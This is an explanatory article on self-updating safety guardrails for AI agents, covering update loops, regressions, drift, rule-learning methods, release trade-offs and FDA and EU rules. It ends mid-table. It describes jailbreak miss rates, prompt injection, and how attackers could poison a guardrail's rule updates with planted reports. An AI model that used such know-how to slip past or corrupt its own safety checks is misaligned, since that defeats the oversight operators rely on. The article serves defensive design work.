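# Safety systems that update their own rules after deployment: how they fail and how to keep them reliable

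## What a self-updating safety layer is and where it can fail

A guardrail is software outside an AI model that checks the model's inputs, outputs or intended actions, and allows or refuses them. Such checks have become more pressing with AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can open documents, send email and change records, because much of what they do can't be undone. Most guardrails don't change after release. A self-updating guardrail collects cases it decided wrongly while in use, turns them into new rules or new training, and enforces the result, in some systems within minutes and without human involvement.

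Self-updating safety layers are appealing because new attacks turn up all the time, and no vendor can list in advance what a particular company regards as confidential or whom it trusts. But an update that fixes one mistake can cause another, and when the system updates itself, there may be nobody watching.

Suppose an office agent sends files for a company's employees under a single safety rule, rule A, which is "if the data is confidential and the recipient is external, refuse". A rule pairs a condition with a decision, and both parts of this condition must hold for rule A to apply. The agent therefore refuses to email the customer database to a private address, but it can send the canteen menu to a caterer because the menu isn't confidential. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example for a system that checks new rules against old ones. All the rules in force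 at one time make up the rule set, and each saved state of the rule set is a version.

A guardrail can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request or action that it refuses, such as a request to send the company's own auditors a ledger they need. A false negative is a harmful one that it allows. For example, Rule A would allow a salary spreadsheet to be sent outside the company if nobody had marked it confidential. The fault there is in the description of the case, not in the rule.

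Both error rates depend heavily on the test cases. Slater (2025), in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, tested Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, on 520 adversarial prompts and 520 harmless ones. It missed about 8% of the adversarial prompts and flagged 224 (43%) of the harmless ones. Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, tested the same classifier on a different collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It missed between 27% and 31% of them, depending on which model was under attack.

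### The update loop

The standard description of software that adjusts itself predates all of these systems and comes from Kephart and Chess (2003), at IBM. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* addressed data centres that had become too complicated for administrators to configure by hand. It proposed giving each component a manager that runs through four steps (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) using a shared store of knowledge. Slater's Self-Improving Safety Framework explicitly applies this model to a guardrail, with one language model to monitor and analyse and another to plan.

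One turn of the loop might begin when an employee in finance asks the office agent to send the ledger to the company's audit firm. The ledger is confidential and the firm is external, so rule A blocks the request.

- Monitor: the guardrail logs the case, with the file, the recipient, the stated purpose and the rule that applied. The employee reports the refusal as a mistake.
- Analyse: a person, or a second language model, works out whether the refusal really was a mistake and what sets this case apart from the ones that rule A exists to stop. Here the answer is a false positive, and what matters is who the recipient is and what the file is for.
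- Plan: a person or a model drafts a change. This is rule B, "audit firm, for the annual audit: allow".
- Execute: version 2 of the rule set, with A and B in it, replaces version 1 on every machine that runs the guardrail.
- Knowledge: all four steps draw on a store that holds the rules, their earlier versions, the logged cases and the reports. In a well-kept system it also holds the reason for each rule.

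### What an update changes

A runtime update is any change to a safety layer while it is in use, and rule B could take three quite different forms.

A rule in a self-updating safety layer could be an explicit condition that an ordinary program tests. The same description of a case then always gets the same decision, and anyone can read or delete the rule. But something, often a language model, must first turn a messy email into fields such as "recipient: external", and any mistake in those fields carries over into the decision.

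A safety layer can also store its rules as sentences in a memory. A judging model, a language model that decides whether to allow or refuse, reads each case together with this written guidance, and an update edits the guidance. AGrail keeps a safety checklist of this kind, and *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) keeps short policy statements with a count of the cases for and against each. A judging model can apply "the audit firm may receive confidential files for the annual audit" to situations that nobody listed, such as one involving a subsidiary of the firm. This is useful, but it also lets a lesson spread further than anyone intended.

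The opposite can also happen. Guardrail models often learn a shortcut from surface patterns to fixed labels, so new policy text in the prompt may not change the model's judgement, as *SingGuard* (2026) warns. Rule B could be stored in the memory and the system could still reject the ledger.

Still, wording can matter a lot. *Persona Guardrail*, by Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues at Uber (2026), gives a judging model a list of the requests that each agent should accept. The team reworded the list once, after studying the guardrail's errors. On a largely synthetic test set, the share of bad messages that got through fell from 9.9% to 4.7%, and the share of legitimate messages refused hardly changed. When the team added a second list, of forbidden requests, the share of bad messages that got through fell again, to 2.0%, but the share of legitimate messages refused rose from 3.6% to 8.2%. A test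 that used only bad messages would have missed that rise and shown the second change as an improvement.

The third form is a change to a classifier's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training sets. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail of this type in production at Sangfor Technologies, a security company where several of them work. Each round of updating produces about 4,000 synthetic conversations, half harmful and half harmless, and retrains the classifier on them. Rule B would become about 2,000 invented emails to auditors that should pass and about 2,000 similar-looking ones that should not. Ming and colleagues favor retraining because, they argue, an attack in a really new form matches none of the rules a system has accumulated. That seems right, but retraining leaves no rule B to read, and removing what the classifier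 learned requires restoring all the earlier weights or training again.

Some systems combine these forms. *Evo-Guard*, by Song, Jiang and colleagues, uses a neural network to predict which safety rules an agent is about to break and another process to draw new rules from risky runs.

### Who makes the change

Kephart and Chess expected automation to advance in stages. It would at first only collect information for administrators, later suggest actions, and, as trust grew, act on lower-level decisions by itself. Guardrails now exist at roughly all three stages.

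At the first level, a person writes the change. Sangfor used to work this way. One team found an attack, analysts triaged it, annotators labelled fresh data, and engineers retrained and redeployed the classifier. Responding to a single threat took from a few days to a couple of weeks, and the company could handle three or four new ones a month.

At the second, software drafts the change and a person approves it. In Uber's system, a program groups errors and proposes edits, but it cannot alter the labels, approve its own draft or change the live policy. A human reviewer must approve every activation. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes the same arrangement on a much smaller scale, in a six-week study of the rules for three coding agents in a personal repository. The agents could add log entries freely but needed the owner's explicit consent to edit a rule.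 It is harder to say how much protection consent gives. The paper cites a finding that users approve 93% of the permission prompts from such tools, which could mean that people click without reading or that most of the requests were fine.

At the third stage, nobody approves the updates. The system that Chang and colleagues built searches the web on a schedule, for example weekly or monthly, for research papers and new jailbreak collections, choosing the collections by popularity. It also checks the model's input and output. When the output check catches an attack that the input check missed, the system stores the prompt so that the input check can recognise it in future. Starting with no stored prompts, the system went from detecting 3% of attacks to 80% after an average of 90 attack prompts. But both the web search and the output check supply only examples of attacks, so the employee who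 could not send the ledger would have no way to complain. Slater's framework also puts new rules into force immediately, though operators can switch individual rules off afterwards.

Sangfor's newer system does not fit neatly into any of the three. People confirm that a reported failure is real and take over if the loop cannot fix it, but the steps in between run without them. Ming and colleagues report that the system adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours with about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process, and that it closed 14 of 15 new threat scenarios by itself in two months. Where a person is involved in the loop matters, as well as whether one is involved at all, because someone who confirms that refusing the ledger was a mistake has not yet seen rule B.

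### Where the loop can fail

The process can fail before anyone drafts a rule, because user reports are sparse and some are wrong. Kim and colleagues point out that people disagree with one another, blame the wrong thing, or report a preference as a safety problem. If the "audit firm" was really a consultancy pitching for work, rule B is based on a mistaken report. Somebody could also plant the report. Kephart and Chess warned that an attacker who manipulates the policies of a self-managing system gains much more leverage over it than they would over an ordinary system. One defence is an evidence gate, a test that keeps a new rule from affecting decisions until enough cases support it.

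Planning adds two more kinds of failure, conflict and regression. Rules A and B conflict as they stand, because both apply to the message (the audit firm is an external recipient and the ledger is confidential) but they give opposite decisions. Unless something determines which rule takes priority, the decision may depend on the order in which a program reads them.

A regression is a case that the guardrail decided correctly before an update and decides wrongly after it. Suppose the draft loses its second half and becomes "audit firm: allow". The guardrail then allows the ledger, but it also allows a confidential merger plan that is unrelated to the audit and that version 1 would have stopped. To catch regressions, engineers can test every version on a reference set, a fixed collection of labelled cases, though this helps only with the kinds of case in the set. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime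 Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) adds that regressions can emerge as accepted rules accumulate, even though each rule passed its own test before it was accepted.

At the execute step, a file containing a good rule can still crash the checking software on every machine that loads it. The layer then either fails open and lets everything through, or fails closed and blocks everything. A staged release limits the damage by sending the update to a small share of machines or traffic first.

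Other failures build up in the knowledge store. Suppose the company hires a different audit firm next year. Rule B keeps allowing confidential files to go to the old firm, which no longer needs them, and nobody reports it because nothing has visibly gone wrong. Rule B is now a stale rule, meaning that the guardrail still enforces it although the reason for it no longer holds. The repository that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi studied gained rules after failures and had no automatic way to retire them.

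Drift is a gradual change in what the guardrail allows and refuses that nobody decided on, and no single step causes it. People notice a refusal immediately because their work stops, but they may never find out that a file went to the wrong recipient. A loop that updates in response to complaints will therefore tend to add exceptions. It might exempt the audit firm, then the law firm, then the tax adviser. Each exception is sensible taken alone, but together they leave rule A covering very little. A loop that learns only from attacks would presumably refuse more and more over time.

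Someone who finds the damage may want to restore an earlier version of the rules, which is called rollback. This works only if the store kept that version, and it also removes every good rule added since. Explaining the bad decision requires a record of which rule applied, which report it came from and who approved it, if anyone did. Kephart and Chess expected policy errors to be very difficult to trace, because a policy affects a system's behaviour only indirectly. An explicit rule such as rule B can at least be looked up, but a decision made by retrained weights may be traceable only to a batch of several thousand synthetic conversations.

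## Deciding what may change while the system is running

Anyone who runs a guardrail has to decide which parts of it may change before a person reviews the change. The argument for changing it quickly is that a fixed guardrail stays exposed to a new attack until people ship a fix. Ming and colleagues measured that exposure at Sangfor in the spring of 2026. The classifier then in production caught only 43% of the harmful messages about gambling, a subject it had not been trained on. An out-of-date guardrail can also block too much. In a test with attacks written as role play, the same classifier caught 97% of the attacks but also flagged 67% of the harmless messages.

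A system that is allowed to update itself may still fail to do so. *AegisLLM* (Cai, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewrites its own prompts instead of relying on a defence trained once. But it scores each rewrite on labelled queries, so someone still has to label examples of the new attack. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) relies on a detector that looks for inputs unlike the training data. When Ming and colleagues tried it on their six new threats, the detector missed two of them entirely, false claims about territory and about physical dangers. They say this happened because the messages read like ordinary text, which is plausible, although they were testing a rival system.

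The argument against fast updates is that every unreviewed change is a new risk, and Sangfor's figures also show this. Ming and colleagues score each version with F1, a measure out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses harmful messages or flags harmless ones. Retraining for gambling raised the score on that threat from 60 to 99 but lowered the score on a general moderation benchmark from 77.8 to 73.8. Later versions recovered most of the loss. *Lattice* (2026) presents guardrails that build and improve themselves as a way to keep up with new threats without a proportional increase in human oversight. That is attractive, but someone can catch a drop like this one only if they have already chosen to monitor the benchmark where it occurs.

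### A framework that releases every rule at once

Slater's Self-Improving Safety Framework prioritizes speed the most. An input filter, the Warden, first checks the user's prompt against the rules learned so far. If the prompt passes, the protected model writes an answer. Before the user sees it, a second language model, GPT-4o, acts as the Adjudicator, which reads the prompt and answer together and blocks the answer if it is harmful. The Adjudicator works from fixed instructions and doesn't learn. When it blocks an answer, GPT-4 Turbo uses the case to write a new rule in about two seconds, and the rule goes straight into the store that the Warden reads.

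The learned rules are either text patterns or similarity checks. One text pattern matches "teach", "instruct" or "show", followed closely by "children" or "kids", followed closely by "firearm", "gun" or "weapon". GPT-4 Turbo wrote it after a prompt about teaching children to use firearms, but it would also block a parent asking how to teach kids about gun safety. For a similarity check, the filter turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and blocks the prompt if its numbers are close enough to those of a prompt that caused trouble before.

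Slater ran five trials on the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, a public collection, starting each trial with an empty rule store. The protected model was a version of Mistral-7B with no safety training. On average, 0.27% of the attacks succeeded, or about seven in 2,600, and each trial produced about 240 rules. Slater then ran the learned rules on 260 harmless prompts. The rules wrongly blocked 4.38% of them, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 43.08%.

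That comparison somewhat overstates the framework's advantage. The 4.38% appears to cover only the learned rules, and a harmless request must also pass the output checker. In a separate test, the checker wrongly flagged 8 of 200 harmless cases. If the two kinds of error rarely overlap, the whole system would refuse about 8% of harmless requests, which is still far better than 43%.

The 0.27% is very weak evidence about learning. Slater states that attack success would stay low with the input filter and the rule writer switched off, because the checker alone catches nearly everything. Another experiment supports this. Slater passed the 41 attacks that Llama Guard 4 had missed to a fresh copy of the framework, which stopped all of them. The checker stopped 36 and the learned rules only 5, though the rules had little chance to do more because the store began empty. Slater also uses the checker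 to measure attack success, so an attack that it misjudges may not be counted as a success.

The rules mainly save time and money. Applying them takes 11 to 15 milliseconds, whereas the checker takes about a second and requires a paid call to an outside service. In the five trials, the rules stopped an average of 278 of the 520 attacks before the protected model answered. Slater also froze 159 rules learned from half of the prompts and tested them on the other half. They blocked 68.5% of the unseen attacks and 2.31% of harmless requests.

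The value of this saving depends on the traffic. Slater acknowledges that harmless requests still go to the checker after they pass the filter, so the rules save time only on attacks. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 hourly requests are attacks. At the rates for the frozen rules, the filter would save 685 calls to the checker each hour and refuse about 2,300 harmless requests. The checker would have caught nearly all of those attacks anyway. The rules therefore seem to do more harm than good on a normal day, though they would be much more useful when the outside service was down.

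An operator could reasonably let similarity rules take effect at once and hold text patterns back for review. In the experiments, the filter blocked no harmless prompts when it used only similarity rules, though it stopped just 36 attacks. With text patterns alone, it stopped 279 attacks but wrongly blocked 5% of harmless prompts. Wrongful blocking was also higher when the framework wrote more rules. It wrote 46 rules and blocked 0.38% of harmless prompts when protecting a model that already refused most attacks by itself, compared with 240 rules and 4.38% for the model with no safety training.

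All this evidence comes from blunt requests sent in a single message. Slater didn't test attacks spread over a conversation, attacks in code or disguised spelling, or instructions hidden in a document that an agent opens. Hidden instructions matter most for something like the office agent. Slater also leaves open how to prune a store that only grows, and whether an attacker could provoke the system into writing rules that block legitimate users.

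### The cost of waiting and the cost of releasing

Suppose a new attack succeeds three times an hour, a rule that would stop it is ready, and reviewing the rule takes eight hours. Waiting for the review would let 8 × 3 = 24 attacks succeed.

Now suppose the company releases the rule immediately. There is a 2% chance that the rule is bad and wrongly blocks 5% of the 100,000 requests that arrive each hour, until somebody withdraws it after two hours. The expected number of wrongly blocked requests is 0.02 × 0.05 × 100,000 × 2 = 200.

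To choose between waiting and releasing, the company has to decide how many times worse a successful attack is than a wrongful refusal. If that ratio is H, waiting does as much harm as 24H wrongful refusals and releasing does as much as 200, so the two are equal when H is about 8.3. If the attack extracts customers' bank details, H is probably in the thousands and the company should release. But if the attack makes a chatbot swear, and the blocked requests are from customers trying to pay, the company should wait.

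A staged release reduces the wrongful refusals a bad rule can cause, but it lets more attacks through. Suppose the rule applies to 5% of traffic for two hours and then, if nothing has gone wrong, to everyone. During those two hours, a bad rule reaches 5,000 requests an hour instead of 100,000, so the expected number of wrongful refusals falls from 200 to 10. But the other 95% of traffic has no protection, so an expected 5.7 more attacks get through.

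| Choice | Successful attacks | Expected wrongful refusals | Does least harm when H is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for review | 24 | 0 | below about 0.55 |
| Staged release | 5.7 | 10 | between about 0.55 and 33 |
| Release to everyone | 0 | 200 | above about 33 |

With these numbers, the staged release is the better choice over a wide range, and reviewing first makes sense only if a wrongful refusal is worse than a successful attack. Different numbers could easily change this. The calculation also assumes, for example, that two hours on 5% of traffic are enough to expose a bad rule. A rule that blocks 5% of requests would cause 250 extra refusals an hour in the small group, which people should notice. A rule that blocks one request in 2,000 would cause two or three an hour and would probably go on to full release.

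The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every bad rule. If they miss half, waiting leads to 24 attacks and 100 wrongful refusals, and immediate release is better once H exceeds about 4.

Averages can also hide the risk of a rare but large failure. Immediate release causes an average of 200 wrongful refusals, but this comes from a 98% chance of none and a 2% chance of 10,000 within two hours. That risk may be acceptable for a shop but not for an emergency service, even though the average is the same for both.

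The figure of 24 attacks also holds only if nothing else would stop them. In Slater's framework, the output checker keeps catching new attacks while a rule is pending, so an eight-hour review would mostly add some extra seconds of checking. Slater's framework therefore has little need to release rules immediately, even though it releases them fastest. The case for immediate release is much stronger where the changeable rules are the only defence.

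### Separating a fixed core from the changeable part

The update loop should not be able to change some parts of the system, starting with whatever is used to evaluate and approve updates. If the loop can edit the reference set, lower the pass mark or add to the list of people who approve rules, a bad rule can get through without anyone breaking procedure.

For example, Sangfor deploys a retrained classifier only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new training data and tries again. Anything in between gets a round of corrective training, and a threat that the system fails on twice goes to the security team. Every version is trained from the same base model, so a bad version that the company discards doesn't affect the next. Ming and colleagues also deliberately keep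 human confirmation of reported failures, because it makes the loop harder to poison.

The output checker is the natural core in Slater's framework, but Slater points out that it is another company's model, and that company can change its behaviour without notice. The operator therefore needs to run the reference set against the core as well, on a schedule, even when nobody has changed a rule.

A core can also limit what form changes can take. For the office agent, the core might hold a version of rule A that blocks sending confidential files to outside recipients unless they are on an approved list. Each entry must state the purpose the approval covers and the date it ends. The loop may propose entries, and the head of finance accepts or rejects them. The exception for the audit firm then becomes one entry, "audit firm, annual audit, until 30 April". The truncated draft that would have let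 the firm receive a merger plan is invalid because it states no purpose.

#### Tightening and loosening

Many designs require more authority to loosen a rule than to tighten one. Engineers can tell which a change does by running the old and new versions on the same cases. If the new version allows any request that the old one refused, the change loosens the guardrail, whatever its author intended.

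The difference exists because wrongly allowing something usually does more harm than wrongly blocking it. A blocked email can generally be sent another way, but nobody can recall a leaked customer database. Attackers also gain more from loosened rules than from tightened ones. Slater's framework reflects this asymmetry. Its learned rules can block, flag or rewrite prompts but can't exempt anything from the output checker, so a bad rule can annoy people but does little to expose them to harm. Rules that rewrite prompts are a partial exception, since they edit the prompt before the blocking rules check it.

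Retraining a classifier is hard to class as tightening or loosening, because it usually does some of each. When Sangfor retrained its classifier for role play, the share of harmless messages flagged in that test fell from 67% to under 2%, while the share of attacks caught barely changed. That was a large loosening, and it was the right thing to do. A company that gives loosening extra scrutiny should probably give every retraining the same scrutiny.

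Wrongful blocking can also be dangerous. For example, a hospital's agent might try to send a patient's confidential allergy record to an ambulance crew from another service. If the loop has automatically tightened the rule on sharing such records with outside recipients after a privacy complaint, the message won't arrive, and the crew could give penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. Slater's checker made mistakes on harmless questions about sexual content, hate speech and violence, topics on which Slater considers caution preferable. But a service that advises victims of abuse would turn away people who need its help if it were that cautious.

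In settings like these, tightening a rule requires authority too. The core can include a short list of requests that the guardrail must always allow, alongside the list it must always refuse, and any new rule has to respect both. Tightening a rule quickly can still be useful during an attack, but the change could expire after a day unless a named person confirms it.

### Approving changes in advance

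Medical regulators have faced a very similar problem. In the United States, a manufacturer must generally submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining an AI model can be such a change. A December 2022 law created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, the FDA reviews them together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make them without applying again.

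FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write such a plan. The plan has three parts, which are the same in the current edition, reissued by FDA in August 2025. The first describes the planned changes. The second is the protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks set beforehand. The third weighs the benefits and risks. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the newer edition also covers when a change still needs a new submission.

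One of the FDA's hypothetical examples in the 2024 edition resembles a guardrail. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided it still detects instability as often as before, within a stated margin. If the new model passes, the manufacturer can release it. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts, that is an improvement, but the manufacturer must apply again before offering the feature because the plan doesn't include a way to test it.

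The margin in that example is measured against the original, unmodified device. Sangfor's 5-point limit applies only to the drop from the previous version, so six consecutive updates could each lose 4 points on the same old threat and still pass, for a total loss of 24 points. Ming and colleagues report no such cumulative loss, but their release rule would not prevent one.

The FDA is willing to consider plans that let software make changes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far these updates can go. It wants each plan to contain a limited number of specific, verifiable changes. It also asks whether there are criteria for returning devices to an earlier version. Changing the plan itself will generally require a new authorisation, so the plan serves as the fixed part of the system. The FDA's guidance is not binding in itself, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised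 plan may be breaking medical device law.

The operator of a loop like Slater's couldn't list its 240 rules in advance, because they depend on which attacks arrive, but could write a plan that limits them. The plan might allow only rules that block by similarity above a fixed threshold, and only if all the rules together wrongly block less than 0.5% of the harmless cases in the reference set. Any change outside those limits would wait for a person to review it.

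Most guardrails don't legally need such a plan. The FDA's guidance covers only AI-enabled medical devices, not the office agent. But a guardrail that checks the ventilator settings an AI system recommends would probably count as part of the device. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reports that an international forum of device regulators has drawn up principles for adopting these plans.

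The EU's AI Act has a comparable mechanism for high-risk systems, which must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market and again after any substantial modification. As adopted in 2024, Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes from reassessment if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

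These duties do not apply yet. For systems in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, the deadline has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The rules for AI in regulated products follow in 2028. The think tank CERRE, which published *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Until the guidelines are final, nobody can say with much confidence how many new rules a guardrail may add before the change counts as substantial.

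Whether the Act's high-risk rules cover a guardrail depends mostly on what it guards. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* summarises the two routes into the high-risk category. One covers AI linked to products or safety components under EU product law, and the other covers the uses in Annex III. On the first route, a "safety component" is part of a product that those laws already regulate, so a guardrail does not automatically count as one. The office agent's guardrail fits neither route.

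A guardrail around an agent that screens job applicants is a harder case, because recruitment falls under Annex III. If the provider relied on the guardrail to meet the Act's requirements, changing it probably counts as changing the high-risk system. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that a business that modifies a high-risk system may take on the provider's obligations under Article 25(1). An employer that buys a recruitment agent and lets the guardrail rewrite itself in response to staff complaints could become responsible for a system it didn't build, unless the vendor had planned for those changes from the beginning.

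## Turning reported failures into new rules

A failure report describes one case, but a rule based on it will also apply to cases that nobody has reported yet. When the employee in finance complains that the office agent refused to send the ledger to the audit firm, many rules would fix the mistake, and the complaint alone isn't enough to determine which one is right. The narrowest would let the agent send this ledger to this auditor today. A wider one would let it send any accounting record to anyone at the firm during the audit. The widest would let it send anything to any professional adviser.

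A new rule can be too broad and apply to cases unrelated to the report. The widest version here would release the merger plan. It can also be too narrow and fail on the next variant, such as when a different auditor at the same firm asks for the payroll file. Blocking rules go wrong in the same two ways, by refusing harmless requests or missing a slightly reworded attack.

The same rule can miss requests it should catch and block harmless ones. In Slater's framework, GPT-4 Turbo turned the prompt "How to pick a lock" into a text pattern that looks for "how to", "instructions" or "guide" shortly before the exact words "pick a lock". The pattern misses someone who asks how to open a padlock without the key, but it blocks someone who asks how to pick a lock for a garden shed and only wants help choosing one.

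Most of the framework's rules seem to have been fairly narrow. Slater froze 159 rules and tested them on unseen attacks, and only 45 matched any, though some of the others may have been sound rules with no relevant attack to match. Broader rules sometimes helped by luck. After a prompt about identity theft, the framework wrote a pattern that included the phrase "avoid detection". Slater found that this pattern would have stopped an unrelated request for suicide instructions that the similarity rules missed. But the same phrase might also block a harmless question about how stealth aircraft avoid detection.

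### Asking a model, or searching the labelled cases

The simplest way to decide how general a rule should be is to let a language model decide. *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) keeps a checklist for each kind of action an agent takes, such as "see whether a file of that name already exists" before moving a file. When the agent attempts an action, one copy of a language model fetches the checks stored for similar actions and rewrites them, merges them or adds new ones. A second copy carries out the checks and deletes any that are redundant, wrong or likely to block legitimate work. In a benchmark of actions on a computer's operating system, AGrail with Claude 3.5 Sonnet allowed 95.6% of normal actions and stopped every prompt injection (an instruction hidden in material the agent reads).

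AGrail can do this without any user reports, but then nobody confirms that a check is right, and accuracy depends heavily on the model. Luo and colleagues ran the same cases in three different orders. Accuracy averaged 99.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hardly varied. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 72.8% and varied by about 8 points either way. Two companies that received the same traffic in a different order could therefore end up with noticeably different guardrails.

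AutoSpec (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from blocking rules that experts wrote and a collection of traces, which are logs of what an agent did, each labelled safe or unsafe. The rules combine conditions that a program can test, such as "makes a network call" or "reads a credential". Each domain has 16 to 24 of these conditions.

AutoSpec narrows or broadens its rules depending on the kind of mistake. If a rule flags a safe trace, it is too broad, and AutoSpec tries adding a condition or an exception. If an unsafe trace gets through, the rules are too narrow, and AutoSpec tries dropping a condition or adding a second rule. In one example, the starting rule blocks every network call. It wrongly flags scripts that run a package manager, a tool for downloading software, so AutoSpec adds an exception for them. The rule also misses a script that sends out a stolen credential by a route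 the network condition doesn't detect, so AutoSpec adds a rule that blocks anything that reads a credential and contacts an outside host.

Trying every combination of conditions would take too long, so AutoSpec uses a logic solver to look for the smallest set of conditions that holds for the missed unsafe traces and for none of the wrongly flagged safe ones. It builds candidate edits from those conditions, runs each on all the labelled traces, and keeps the one with the best F1 score. It repeats this until no edit improves the score, the score reaches a target, or it runs out of rounds.

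The experts' rules for agents that write code were too broad. They caught 97% of the unsafe traces, but nearly half of the traces they flagged were safe. The rules for simulated household robots were too narrow, missing 35 of the 52 unsafe traces, though they never flagged a safe one. AutoSpec raised the F1 score from 69.8 to 98.0 for code and from 49.3 to 93.3 for robots.

These results are probably too good. Ma and colleagues say they tested the rules on traces kept out of the search, but the robot results cover all 52 unsafe robot traces they had. In a separate experiment, AutoSpec learned from 70% of the tasks and scored 95.7 for code and 84.2 for robots on the remaining 30%. I would trust those numbers more if the robot test had more than 30 traces.

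The code test was probably also easier than real work. A language model wrote the 100 safe code traces and was told to avoid triggering the security conditions, which would have made them easier to tell apart from the unsafe ones.

AutoSpec can only distinguish cases using the conditions it has. If none of them tests for a current audit contract, no edit to the rules can separate the audit firm from a consultancy pitching for work. The mistakes that remain after a search show where a new condition would help. A more serious weakness is that the search treats every label as correct. If an employee wrongly labels a refused email as safe, AutoSpec will look for an exception that lets the email through, and may well find one that fits all the other traces.

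### Broad rules and local rules

Kim and colleagues designed LiSA to work when reports are few and some are wrong. Its base guardrail never changes. At the end of each day, a stronger model reads that day's reported mistakes and writes up to three broad rules, each with a recommended decision and a count of the cases for and against it. One rule allows people in confidential jobs to share public information, such as a conference schedule.

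Broad rules make the most of a few reports, but they fail where similar cases need opposite decisions. Kim and colleagues calculate the most a finer rule could gain by multiplying the share of traffic that the broad rule covers by the share of those cases that need the less common decision. If emails to the audit firm make up 4% of all emails, and 10% of those should not be sent, a rule that allows them all gets 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4% of all emails wrong. Finer rules can correct at most that 0.4%, and they gain nothing where every case needs the same decision.

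LiSA therefore writes local rules only where similar reports have conflicting decisions. It groups reported cases by meaning, finds the groups that contain both acceptable and unacceptable cases, and looks for details that differ between the two. In the experiments, one group involved telling other people that a friend had attended a public lecture. The acceptable cases mostly involved ordinary lectures and interfaith events, and the unacceptable ones mostly involved fringe groups with radical beliefs. LiSA stored a pair of rules that included these details, one for the acceptable cases and one for the unacceptable ones. For the office agent, a pair might allow it to send the audit firm the ledger but not the merger plan.

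For each new request, LiSA retrieves at most two broad rules and two local rules on similar subjects and passes them to the judging model. The model must mark each rule as applicable or not before it decides. If LiSA finds no usable rule, the base guardrail decides alone.

### The evidence gate

LiSA shows a broad rule to the judging model only after the rule passes an evidence gate. The gate distinguishes between a rule that was right in its only case and one that was right in all ten of its cases, even though both have a perfect record.

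The gate treats the rule's true accuracy, the share of future cases it would decide correctly, as an unknown number between 0 and 1. Before any evidence arrives, every value is equally likely. After *s* supporting cases and *c* contradicting ones, the probabilities follow a standard curve called the Beta distribution, and the rule's confidence is a low quantile of that curve:

confidence = low quantile of Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*)

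When the confidence figure is the 10% quantile, there is a 90% probability that the rule's true accuracy is higher. If *s* cases support the rule and none contradict it, the probability that its accuracy is below *x* is *x*^(*s* + 1), so the 10% quantile is 0.1^(1/(*s* + 1)). One supporting case gives 0.1^(1/2), or about 0.32, and ten give 0.1^(1/11), or about 0.81.

| Supporting cases | Contradicting cases | Share correct | Confidence at 10% quantile | Confidence at 5% quantile |
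|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.63 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 15 | 5 | 75% | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Kim and colleagues use the stricter 5% quantile and accept a broad rule once its confidence reaches 0.55. A rule with no contradicting cases needs five supporting cases to pass, though four bring it just short of the threshold. With one contradicting case, it needs seven supporting cases.

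The threshold of 0.55 is a fairly low bar. A rule that was wrong in 5 of 20 cases passes, though one that was right in all four of its cases does not. Kim and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected error of any rule that passes, but at their settings that limit is (1 − 0.55) + 0.05, or 50%. They describe 0.55 as a starting point that each operator should adjust. A higher threshold requires much more evidence. At 0.9, a rule would need 28 supporting cases in a row.

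Local rules do not go through the gate, because they warn the judging model that similar cases have been decided both ways, and the gate would tend to remove those warnings. The model receives these rules with their counts and decides how much weight to give them. VEPA, which checks new rules against old ones, uses a version of the same gate.

### Testing the gate with wrong feedback

Kim and colleagues simulated deployment with three sets of test cases, two about privacy and one about harmful actions by agents. In the privacy tests, the guardrail decided 50 requests a day for ten days. Each evening, LiSA received the requests the guardrail had got wrong, along with the correct decisions, and updated its rules. The team then measured the guardrail on 500 cases that it never used for learning. The test of harmful actions used 60 requests a day for five days, and 116 cases for measurement.

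The researchers compared LiSA with AGrail and with two other memory systems, Synapse and ReasoningBank, which they adapted for the comparison. Synapse shows the judging model similar past mistakes. ReasoningBank turns mistakes into broad written rules, much as LiSA does, but has no local rules and no gate. To imitate unreliable users, the researchers also ran versions in which each reported decision had a 10% or 20% chance of being reversed. The scores below are F1 on the last day, averaged over allowing and refusing.

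| System | Correct feedback | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base guardrail, no updates | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| AGrail | 85.7 | 84.6 | 83.2 |
| Synapse | 89.1 | 87.8 | 86.3 |
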